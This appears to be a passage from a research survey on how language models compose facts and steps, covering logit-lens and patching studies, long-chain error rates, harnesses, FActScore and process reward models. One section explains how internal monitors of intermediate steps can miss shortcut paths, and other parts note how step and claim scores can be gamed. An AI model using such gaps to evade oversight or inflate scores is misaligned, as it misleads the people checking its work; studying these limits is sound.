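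The results from 2026 mostly concern smaller models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 chains. The models got nearly every single hop right but only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions, depending on the model and the wording. They often stopped at the intermediate step, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two far larger open models still missed roughly a third of simple two-hop questions without written steps. It also found that when a model failed to add two facts correctly, both facts were often readable inside the network but the total was not.

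Missing facts can't explain a model's failure when the prompt supplies them all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asks when someone in the second group was born. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. In the main series of models, which went up to eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, only the largest transformers did better, scoring about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of background text. Commercial models train on far more text, so the result shows how late the skill appears in ordinary training, without setting a limit on how well models can learn it.

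### Right answers without the bridge

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without working out the intermediate step, so correct answers need careful interpretation. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may reply "the United States" without identifying the year. The actress and the country may have occurred together in many training texts, or the United States may just be a good guess. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

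A stricter method is to invent the facts, so that no earlier text could have linked them to an answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. The second result shows that composition does occur without written steps, since nothing in training connected the invented subject to the final answer.

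The failure matters just as much to anyone who hopes to infer a model's overall behaviour from its parts. A developer who teaches a model two new facts and confirms that it can recite both still can't assume that it will combine them.

### The logit lens

To learn whether the bridge entity played any part in an answer, researchers have to look between the layers. The simplest tool for this is the *logit lens*. A model normally turns only its last layer's vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same final step early, to the residual stream h after some layer l:

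LogitLens(hₗ) = W_U · norm(hₗ)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U is the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes the calculation as finding which token the model would output if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Its example is a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A high score for "spider" in a middle layer would suggest that the model had found the intermediate step.

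The Brown researchers used the lens on the three-billion-parameter Llama 3. At each layer they recorded the reciprocal rank (1 for the top-scoring token, 1/2 for the second and so on) of the bridge and the answer. They took the highest value over all positions from the subject onwards.

Two patterns emerged. In the first, f(x) became readable before g(f(x)) or along with it, as expected if the model composes. In the second, which the researchers call direct, or idiomatic, the answer appeared with no detectable trace of f(x). About 82% of the examples were close to one pattern or the other.

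Which route the model took depended on the task, and the best predictor was the geometric relation between the input and answer vectors. Every token has one vector where it enters the model and another where it leaves. For some tasks, adding the same vector to any input's vector gives a result close to the final answer's output vector. The model can then reach the answer in one step, and in those tasks the bridge tended to be absent. Across tasks, how closely a task fit this pattern accounted for 65% of the variation in how visible the bridge was (r² = 0.65), and in four other models r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. With a different decoding method it fell to 0.30, so the strength of the relationship depends partly on the method used to detect the bridge.

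How visible the bridge was on a task was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). Tasks where the bridge was plainly visible were not much more likely to be answered correctly, and the bridge was also visible in many wrong answers. We can therefore infer little about how the model produced an answer from the fact that it is correct.

### What the lens can miss

The model may represent the bridge entity even when the lens cannot find it. The lens only detects information in the form that the output layer uses, but a middle layer may represent Mary Shelley with a direction that corresponds to no word. The lens also works one token at a time, so it has trouble distinguishing names that share a first token.

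The model may also have used a different intermediate value. To double 699 + 10, it can add first, which gives 709 and then 1418, or it can double 699 to get 1398 and then add 20. If it doubles first, a search for 709 would find nothing even though the model did compose. A middle layer also need not represent a single value, since Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) found middle layers that represented a set of possible intermediate answers.

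The opposite error is to find an intermediate value that has no effect on the model's answer. The Brown researchers checked for this by *patching*, or copying a vector from one run of the model into another. One prompt asked for the German translation of a word's opposite, and another asked for the Spanish translation of a different word's opposite. They took the vector from the German run at the point where the intermediate word was most readable and put it into the Spanish run. If the vector carried the opposite of the German prompt's word, the Spanish run should now produce that opposite in Spanish, which neither prompt asked for.

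The score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, while that of the Spanish word for the new opposite rose by 0.20. The score of the German answer also rose, by 0.24, so the vector carried more than the intermediate word. The effects were smaller for chains from products to companies, and in arithmetic the patch mostly transferred the donor's final answer. The causal evidence is therefore fairly good for opposites and translations but weak for the rest.

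### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known causal test of a bridge entity. The test examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The correct completion is Austin, and the bridge entity is Texas.

Researchers built a stand-in for a language model out of features, which are directions in the model's activations that each represent roughly one concept. They used the stand-in to draw an *attribution graph*, which shows which features raise or lower which others on a single prompt. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so two-step reasoning and a shortcut operated at the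 same time.

The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model began to name other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model produce something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

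That swap is much stronger evidence than a lens reading because it changes the proposed intermediate value and produces the answer that composition predicts. But it covers only one sentence and a few variants. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as successes that don't represent the model's behaviour in general.

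In separate work on Claude, Anthropic describes a small set of internal patterns, which it calls the J-space, that causally affect multi-step answers. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. Simple fact recall doesn't depend on these patterns, and Claude continued to converse normally when the researchers blocked them. Recalling a fact on its own and recalling it as a step in a longer question may therefore use different mechanisms, which would help explain why success at one doesn't carry over to the other.

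With more hops, it becomes doubtful that models recall the facts in order. Liu and colleagues decoded the entities in chains of up to four facts. If models went hop by hop, each bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than whatever depends on it. The results for two-hop questions were consistent with this. In four-hop questions, however, Llama 3-8B's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question, while the first bridge became readable only at layer 5.6, at the subject. They conclude that the model recalls many related facts early, in parallel, and selects among them later. The layer where an entity becomes readable may not be where the model computes it, and the method is noisy in early layers, but it seems unlikely that the model works through these chains one hop at a time.

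### How training produces the second hop

Nobody can list everything a commercial model was trained on, so the cleanest evidence on how composition arises comes from small networks trained on invented facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on a random web of entities and relations. The training data included every fact individually, and some facts also appeared in two-hop questions.

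The network eventually answered new two-hop questions correctly if it had practised the second fact as part of other two-hop questions, even when it had seen the first fact only on its own. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to a division of labour between layers. By layer 5 the network has a vector for the bridge entity. It must then look up the second fact from that vector in the layers that remain. But when a fact appears alone, the lower layers find the answer by themselves, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output token. They never learn to look that fact up. Two experiments support this account:

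- The researchers replaced the bridge's vector with the same entity's vector from an unrelated fact. Early in training this ruined the answer, and later it didn't. The change came at the same time as the improvement on new questions, so the network had settled on one reusable vector for each entity.
- They fitted a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer. For single facts it was almost exact, as we would expect if the upper layers only translate. For two-hop questions the fit was clearly worse.

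They then let the network run the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could use whatever the first had learned to look up. This looped network generalised to all the kinds of question that the original had failed. (In practice it's a different architecture, and few language models use it.)

The account fits other findings on pretrained models. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that signs of the first hop get stronger as models grow, while performance on the second hop hardly changes. The statement "the model knows g" is also incomplete, because the network can store a fact where a direct question can reach it but the layers that perform a second hop cannot.

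Better scores on two-hop questions don't always come from better composition. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* describes a training method that adds examples mapping each bridge entity to itself, to align its form as the output of the first hop with its form as the input to the second. Networks trained this way can answer kinds of two-hop questions they weren't trained on, but the paper attributes this to a direct shortcut from subject to answer, which training happens to favour, rather than to two-step inference.

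### Path ambiguity

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, asked when training would lead a network to form an intermediate value. Mary Shelley wrote both *Frankenstein* and *The Last Man*. Suppose a network learns that the author of *Frankenstein* was born in 1797 and that the author of *The Last Man* was too. The shared birth year is some evidence that the two phrases are interchangeable. If the network then learns that the author of *Frankenstein* was born in London, it can give the right birthplace for the author of *The Last Man* by substituting one phrase for the other.

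Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they give the same result in at least k shared contexts. The *coverage* of the training data is the set of inputs that can be reached from it by substituting equivalent fragments, and generalising beyond that set needs some other mechanism. In their experiments with randomly generated functions, accuracy rose with k inside the coverage but stayed at chance outside it. The network's vectors for interchangeable fragments gathered into clusters, one for each intermediate value.

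They also proved how much data this takes. With n possible tokens, a learner that relies on substitution needs roughly nᶜ training examples to master all two-hop combinations of practised parts, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

For k = 2 that gives an exponent of 2.25, and the transformers tested needed data in proportion to n^2.26. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires almost five times as many examples. The exponent was nearly the same for networks of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so the larger network didn't need much less data. Writing out the intermediate values lowered the exponent, from 2.58 to 1.76 for three hops.

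Substitution fails when one input affects the answer in two ways. One example is the question "How old was the author when the book came out?", because the book determines both the author and the publication date. Mary Shelley was 20 when *Frankenstein* appeared and 28 when *The Last Man* did, so the two books are not interchangeable here even though they have the same author. Chang and colleagues call this *path ambiguity*.

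In the test, the function changed from f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃) to an ambiguous version in which x₂ also feeds directly into f₂. With 50 tokens, networks learned the ordinary version from about 20,000 examples, but failed on the ambiguous version even with 50,000, out of roughly 61,000 possible combinations of practised parts. Writing out the intermediate steps improved performance on the ambiguous version but did not eliminate the failure.

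After extremely long training, one network did reach 96% on the ambiguous task, but its vectors still showed no common representation of the intermediate value, which a textbook two-step solution would contain. They clustered only by the combination of that value and x₂, as if the network kept a separate Mary Shelley for each of her books. The logit lens is unreliable on such a network, and Chang and colleagues add that it can also fail on the ordinary version of the task, because the clusters need not line up with vectors for words.

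### Adjectives and nouns

Activations and answers can come apart in the other direction as well. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, gave the same models a test of behaviour and a test of internal representations. The material was phrases like "red car", and they asked three things:

- Does the phrase imply the noun? Someone who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
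- Does the adjective carry over to a broader noun? A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
- Does the model avoid being fooled by spelling? A trenchcoat is a coat and a turncoat is not.

Dhar and colleagues tested twelve models from four families. On the first task, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 78 in its base version and 18 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. On the second task, no model scored above 43. For the internal test, they trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the model's hidden vectors on these two tasks, and compared the words' vectors directly on the third. The results beat a random baseline across models and layers and varied much less between versions of a model.

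They conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't reliably use it. However, some of the models may not have engaged with the question at all, in which case their answers are poor evidence about composition. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on the second task. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, a model that always gives the same answer gets exactly that score on this measure. Three of the models also share a score of 78.49 on the first task.

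The evidence from inside the model is also limited, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier can extract information that the model never uses, and they ran no causal test, so we can't tell from their scores alone whether the model or the classifier combined the adjective with the noun.

### What a check on the intermediate value would check

Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a model gives the right birth year for the author of every book on a list of a thousand. Direct questions confirm that the model names every author correctly, and further questions confirm that it knows all their birth years. These results would be enough for a program that looks up the author and then passes the name to a second lookup, because the second lookup is correct for every name the first returns. They are not enough for a model that answers without first naming the author, because nobody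 has shown that it joins the two lookups, or uses them at all, when it answers the combined question.

A monitor that decodes the bridge from the middle layers, and approves the answer if it finds the right author, may be checking for a step the model didn't use. When the model goes directly from book to year, there is no author to find, and a strict monitor will reject good answers. When the author is readable but a shortcut determines the output, the monitor will approve the answer anyway. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first hop.

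The same problem affects corrections. If a developer changes the author a model has stored for a book, but the model has separately memorised the author's birth year as a fact about the book, the edit will leave the old year unchanged.

A guarantee based on the monitor would need three further results for every input in the stated set: the intermediate value is present in a form the monitor can read, changing that value changes the answer as g prescribes, and no other path affects the answer. The Dallas experiment establishes the second result for a handful of prompts, but its graph shows another path affecting the answer, which contradicts the third.

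A simpler remedy is to connect the two steps outside the network. The developer can ask for the author, start a new conversation that contains only the name, and ask for the birth year. Only the name then passes from the first step to the second, so the rule for chaining specifications applies. This requires an extra call and works only where someone can specify the steps in advance. Asking the model to write the author's name before its answer is not equivalent, because the book's title is still in the context and every later token can attend to it. The model can write "Mary Shelley" and still get the year directly from *Frankenstein*.

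## Multiplication and shortest paths as the number of steps grows

Many tasks need dozens of steps rather than two. Long multiplication is a convenient example because each step is easy, schoolchildren learn the rule for combining them, and a tester can lengthen the problem by adding digits. Finding the shortest route on a map is a useful example for similar reasons.

### Multiplication as a computation graph

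Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, drew such tasks as *computation graphs*. Each node in the graph holds a value, and arrows run into it from the values that produce it. A simplified graph for 7 × 49 has these steps:

- 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a last digit of 3 and a carry of 6.
- 7 × 4 = 28.
- 28 + 6 = 34.
- Writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

The longest chain runs from the digit 9 through 63, the carry and 34 to 343, so this graph has a depth of four. Extra digits make a graph deeper and wider.

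The language models of the time could manage only small graphs. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. Even after training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, much as recurrent networks had failed on SCAN's longer commands. Training it to write out every step gave the same pattern.

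Dziri and colleagues proposed that models succeed by matching fragments of graphs from their training data. To test this, they took each value in a model's working, together with everything leading up to it, and counted how often the same fragment occurred in the training data. Fragments from correctly solved problems occurred significantly more often than fragments from failed ones.

This is only a correlation, and the frequent fragments may be the easier ones. There is more direct evidence that the models used shortcuts. They learned, for example, that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working.

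### The arithmetic of chained steps

*Faith and Fate* also argues that long chains tend to fail because errors accumulate. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the answer. Then all n steps succeed with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps without error 99% of the time, it would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

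Real errors are rarely independent. The exact probability of completing a chain of n steps is p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ, where pₖ is the chance of getting step k right given that every earlier step was right. Success on the earlier steps may indicate that the problem is easy, which raises the later terms. In the extreme case, a model misreads 1% of problems, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no errors on the rest. Its accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its 100-step chains. The later terms can also fall, for instance if a model becomes less reliable as its text gets longer. If they decline steadily from 99% to 97% over 100 steps, the model completes only about 13% of its chains.

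Self-correction can change the estimate even more. Let sₙ be the chance that the working is correct after n steps, and let c be the chance that a model recovers from an earlier mistake at any given step. Then

sₙ = (1 − ε) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁)

As the number of steps grows, accuracy settles at c/(c + ε), where ε is the chance of making a mistake at each step and c is the chance of repairing an outstanding one. Dziri and colleagues derived this value as an upper bound on accuracy and assumed that models recover only by luck, which makes c tiny. With ε = 0.01, accuracy settles at about 1% if c is 0.0001, but at 90% if c is 0.09.

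So whether the formula supports pessimism or optimism depends on c, which researchers have to measure. Using a single value of c also overestimates the reliability of a model with blind spots. If the model makes an error it can never detect in 0.1% of steps, those errors alone ruin about 10% of 100-step chains.

### Reasoning models and calculators

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have improved a great deal at multiplication. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits matched. The scores, in per cent, were:

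| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6 | 42.2 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Progress has been slower when models don't write out their steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right this way, but even frontier models cannot do five-digit ones.

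Models that write out their working can still make mistakes when they combine intermediate results. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79. It correctly wrote down 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. A far smaller network in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) also got the one-digit products right but scored zero on multi-digit problems. This was partly because the format of its working made it do the hardest calculation, adding as many as nine numbers, in a single unwritten step.

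A model with a calculator avoids the long chain of steps, because it only has to enter the right numbers and copy the result. If it does each of these correctly 99% of the time, it succeeds about 98% of the time, whether the numbers have three digits or thirty.

Software can take over route-finding in the same way. In *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 got worse at finding shortest paths as the paths got longer. *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs* (2026) describes systems in which the model instead writes a program to find the path, or suggests waypoints to a conventional search algorithm.

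### New maps and longer routes

Researchers have to take away a model's calculators and search programs to study what it can do alone. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses route-finding to study transfer to new maps separately from transfer to longer distances. People easily transfer what they know to new maps. In an example from *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, someone who has learned to find the shortest walking routes in New York can do the same in Paris with a map.

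Tong and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch. They first trained it on random walks on every map, from which it could learn which places are neighbours. They then trained it on shortest routes on only one map, a grid of 2,000 places with some connections blocked. Given a start and an end, the model had to output a string of compass directions.

The model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps where it had never seen one. Its success rate dropped sharply on routes longer than those in training, even on the familiar map. The random walks were all much longer than the training routes, so unfamiliarity with long sequences probably doesn't explain the drop.

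A long route may fail because it is more likely to contain a difficult stretch, or because the model goes wrong even when it could handle every stretch alone. To tell these apart, the researchers cut each long route into two parts, both within the training length, and tested the model on each part separately:

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
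| Whole route correct, given both parts correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The last row implies a compositionality gap of 19% for the shorter group and 41% for the longer one. Success on whole routes fell by 24 points between the groups. Harder parts account for only about 4 of these, while about 18 come from routes that the model failed even though it could solve both parts. (The rest comes from routes it solved despite failing on a part.)

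Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability. However, the researchers chose the point where the two parts meet, which lies on a shortest route. A model answering the whole question has to find that point without help, so the gap may reflect difficulty with planning as well as with joining the parts.

Most of the methods tried had little effect on the decline. Reinforcement learning, which here rewarded the model for every correct route, made training more stable but never beat the best result from ordinary training on example routes. Picking the shortest of ten attempts raised success rates, but they still fell as the routes got longer.

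Training on a few slightly longer routes worked much better. When routes of 32 and 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. Shorter routes helped little even at 12% of the data, and 80-step routes made performance worse. This method extends a model's range with little extra data, but the training data then includes routes longer than 30 steps, so the result doesn't show generalisation to greater lengths.

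On new maps, training on more pairs of places helped more than training on more routes per pair. With the same small training budget, one route for each of many pairs gave 94% success, while 32 routes for each of fewer pairs gave 82%.

### Learning to combine written steps

The route-finding model had to answer without reasoning first. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what changes when a model trains on written intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. They used invented two-hop facts, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The model trained on every fact individually, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of the facts. The hardest test questions combined facts from the remaining 5%.

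Without written steps, an eight-layer network could not answer these questions even after millions of training steps. This agrees with the earlier results on facts that appeared in training only on their own. With written steps, the network learned to solve familiar kinds of combination within about 4,000 training steps, and later solved the new ones almost perfectly too.

The logit lens and patching suggest why. The network finds the bridge entity in its middle layers and writes it down. The written entity then re-enters the network at the first layer, so the second lookup can use every layer, not just those left over from the first. Even a two-layer network was enough when it could write the bridge entity down. Wrong second steps in fewer than 20% of the training examples did little harm, but errors in both steps were much more damaging.

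Yao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error for new combinations, which is small if each written step follows the same pattern in testing as in training. But an upper bound can't prove that networks without written steps must fail, so the evidence for that claim comes from the experiments. The researchers acknowledge that the simpler skills are much harder to identify in real tasks.

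*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills, such as substituting one expression into another, from *routing*, the choice of which earlier result a skill uses. Worked examples always show both together. If every example substitutes into the line just above, a model can copy the pattern without learning that substitution also works on earlier lines.

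According to Kong and colleagues, reinforcement learning can separate the two because the model tries variations and is rewarded for those that work. Suppose 10% of its attempts reuse an earlier line, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 20% of the time. Successful attempts with reuse then make up 6% of all attempts, and successful attempts without it make up 18%. A quarter of the rewarded attempts involve reuse, up from a tenth of all attempts, so training on them makes reuse more common. If the model never tries reuse, it has no successful examples of it to learn from.

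The researchers tested this on chains of string operations, training models on chains of three and testing them on unseen chains of four. Reinforcement learning on whole chains taught models the individual operations about as well as direct practice did, and also helped with new chains. When the researchers withheld an operation from this training, practising it alone did not restore performance, but practising chains that contained it did.

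These results seem to conflict with the route experiments, in which reinforcement learning added no new ability. The choice of practice problems may explain the difference. Tong and colleagues used the same set of routes for both kinds of training. Kong and colleagues got their best results when worked examples covered every individual operation and reinforcement learning focused on combinations missing from those examples. Going from three operations to four is also a modest extension.

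### Several tasks in one prompt

A model can do worse when given several questions at once, even if it does not have to combine the answers. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated questions in one prompt and asked for all the answers. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked each one alone, and they measured its baseline accuracy on fresh attempts at the same questions. They scored each question separately, so the score could not fall merely because independent errors accumulated.

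Accuracy still fell on most of the datasets. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 lost the most. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so the context limit doesn't explain the drop.

They were, however, reasoning less about each question. In the open models, where the researchers could count the tokens, reasoning per question shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions k:

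reasoning in a group ÷ reasoning alone ≈ kᵐ

The median value of m was −0.54, which means each question in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Every question loses roughly the same share, so those that need long reasoning are most likely to fail. For any one model, the questions most likely to fail were largely the same whatever the group's size (a correlation of 0.81), but they mostly differed between models (0.24).

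Li and colleagues don't know why models cut their reasoning this way, and they tested only groups of independent questions from the same dataset. The result is still a problem for the chain calculation, which relies on accuracies that testers usually measure one step at a time. A step that needs long reasoning may not get it in the middle of a larger job. Li and colleagues suggest that agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, should hand such steps to another agent with a fresh context.

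### Moving composition into software

That suggestion moves some of the composition out of the model and into its *harness*, the software that decides what text each call to the model receives and what happens to the output. Many harnesses give the model the entire history of a task at every step. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained models in a different kind of harness, called a Recursive Language Model, which stores the long text outside the model. A root model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece, and combines the results.

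Suppose the task is to count the spam in a file of 10,000 messages. The program can have a model label 20 messages at a time, then add up the labels itself. A file ten times as long needs ten times as many calls, but each call looks like the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as *locally in-distribution*, meaning each gets a familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new.

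A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With a recursive harness, its scores on the long versions rose along with its training scores. Without a harness, it often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. On tasks that a program alone could solve, such as following links through a graph, a simpler harness that let the model run code also did well. The recursive calls were most useful when each piece of text needed reading and judgement.

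The gains were smaller on eight harder benchmarks that didn't directly share the training tasks' structure. In the recursive harness, training on short tasks raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model, from 46.1 to 48.5. The weaker Qwen3 model rose from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as its score of 22.6 without a harness. The stronger model improved more, to 58.5, when trained on synthetic tasks, but those tasks were designed with knowledge of the benchmark families, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar problems.

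Zhang and colleagues also tested chains of four tasks in which each correct answer unlocks the next task. The model trained on synthetic tasks solved 97.5% of them individually. If errors were independent, it would complete 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the chains, and the test allowed a second attempt at each task, which should raise the rate. But when the model worked through all four tasks in a single run, it completed only 55.2% of the chains. After further training to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 77.5%. Without that training, a hint to do this lowered the completion rate from 55.2% to 47.2%. The researchers had selected tasks that the model did well on, so 90% is probably too high an expectation, but selection is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 35 points.

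These results favour putting composition in the software, at least for models that have learned to use it. Doing so also makes it easier to guarantee how the parts are combined. In the spam example, an engineer could read the program and prove that it sends every message to the model exactly once, however long the file is. The labels would still come from a model, whose error rate can be measured but whose accuracy would not be proved. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the total is off by at most 1% of the messages, which may be acceptable for a count, whereas a single wrong digit makes the answer to a multiplication wrong. The root model also writes a new program for each task, so the engineer would have to check every program before relying on it.

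## Checking a long answer one step or claim at a time

Software that splits a job into small calls also produces small outputs, which are easier to check than long ones. A checker can divide a long answer in a similar way even when a model wrote it in one go. Researchers mainly use three kinds of piece:

- *Reasoning steps.* Process supervision grades every line of a worked solution, whereas outcome supervision grades only the final answer.
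- *Factual claims.* Atomic-claim checking breaks prose into short statements and looks each one up.
- *Sub-questions.* Factored cognition splits the question itself, and separate people or copies of a model answer the pieces without seeing the rest.

### Looking up every claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, worked with biographies written by language models. They chose claims as the unit because sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of them mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. The score for an answer is

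(claims that the source supports) / (all claims in the answer)

and a model's score is the average over the prompts it agrees to answer.

Take this short answer about Mary Shelley: "Mary Shelley was born in London in 1797. Her first novel, *Dracula*, appeared in 1818. It is about a scientist who makes a living creature." It contains five claims:

1. Mary Shelley was born in London.
2. She was born in 1797.
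3. Her first novel was *Dracula*.
4. Her first novel appeared in 1818.
5. Her first novel is about a scientist who makes a living creature.

Only the third claim is false, since the novel was *Frankenstein*, so the answer scores 4/5. But claims 4 and 5 depend on claim 3. If the checker writes them as "*Dracula* appeared in 1818" and "*Dracula* is about a scientist who makes a living creature", both become false and the score drops to 2/5. Min and colleagues had human annotators mark some facts as irrelevant, including those that depended on an earlier unsupported fact, and their published scores count these against the model. An automatic checker also has to settle how to score dependent claims every time it replaces a pronoun.

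Omissions don't lower the score, so the one-sentence answer "Mary Shelley was born in London" scores 100%. Min and colleagues say that they measure precision, not recall, and that a model can improve its score by writing less or declining to answer.

The method also fails to detect misleading emphasis. Suppose somebody asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the model's answer is that the book appeared in 1818 without an author's name and that the poet Percy Shelley wrote its preface. Wikipedia supports every claim, but most readers would think Percy wrote the book.

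The score also gives every claim equal weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates this assumption. Equal weighting does little harm in a biography, but medical advice with nine correct remarks and one wrong dose would still score 90%.

Models from 2023 scored poorly even on this lenient measure. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure. All three systems made more errors later in their answers. Min and colleagues suggest that early errors lead to later ones, though models also tend to begin with the best-known facts.

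### Grading the steps of a solution

Errors in a biography may be unrelated to each other, but one bad step can ruin a mathematical solution. Process supervision therefore trains a second model, called a process reward model, to judge each step. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether final answers were right, so it may give high scores to solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

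An earlier comparison on grade-school problems had found little difference between the two. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, GPT-4, and harder problems. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers preferred to show them solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because it must have missed a mistake in each one.

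For the test, a generator based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The process model scored a solution by estimating the probability that each step was correct and multiplying these probabilities together. The solutions it picked had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%.

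The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the main result doesn't isolate the effect of labelling steps. To isolate it, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process model instead of humans to label them. Process supervision did better there too. However, all these scores count correct final answers, so they don't measure how many of the chosen solutions had sound steps throughout.

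A "correct step" is also harder to define than it seems. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) noted that earlier work had never formally defined the term, and proposed two axioms, that the answer is right if every step is correct and that it is wrong if any step is incorrect. In the ordinary sense of "incorrect", models often break the second axiom, as they did in multiplication when they got the right answer despite an error in the working. Under the axioms, a step with such an error counts as correct because the final answer is right.

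A popular way to label steps without humans has a similar weakness. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes methods that cut a solution off after some step, have a model finish it many times, and label the step with the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75. A false step that the model usually recovers from therefore gets a high label.

### Step checkers in 2025 and 2026

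According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), reward models trained on such data typically failed on problems harder than those in the standard collections, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

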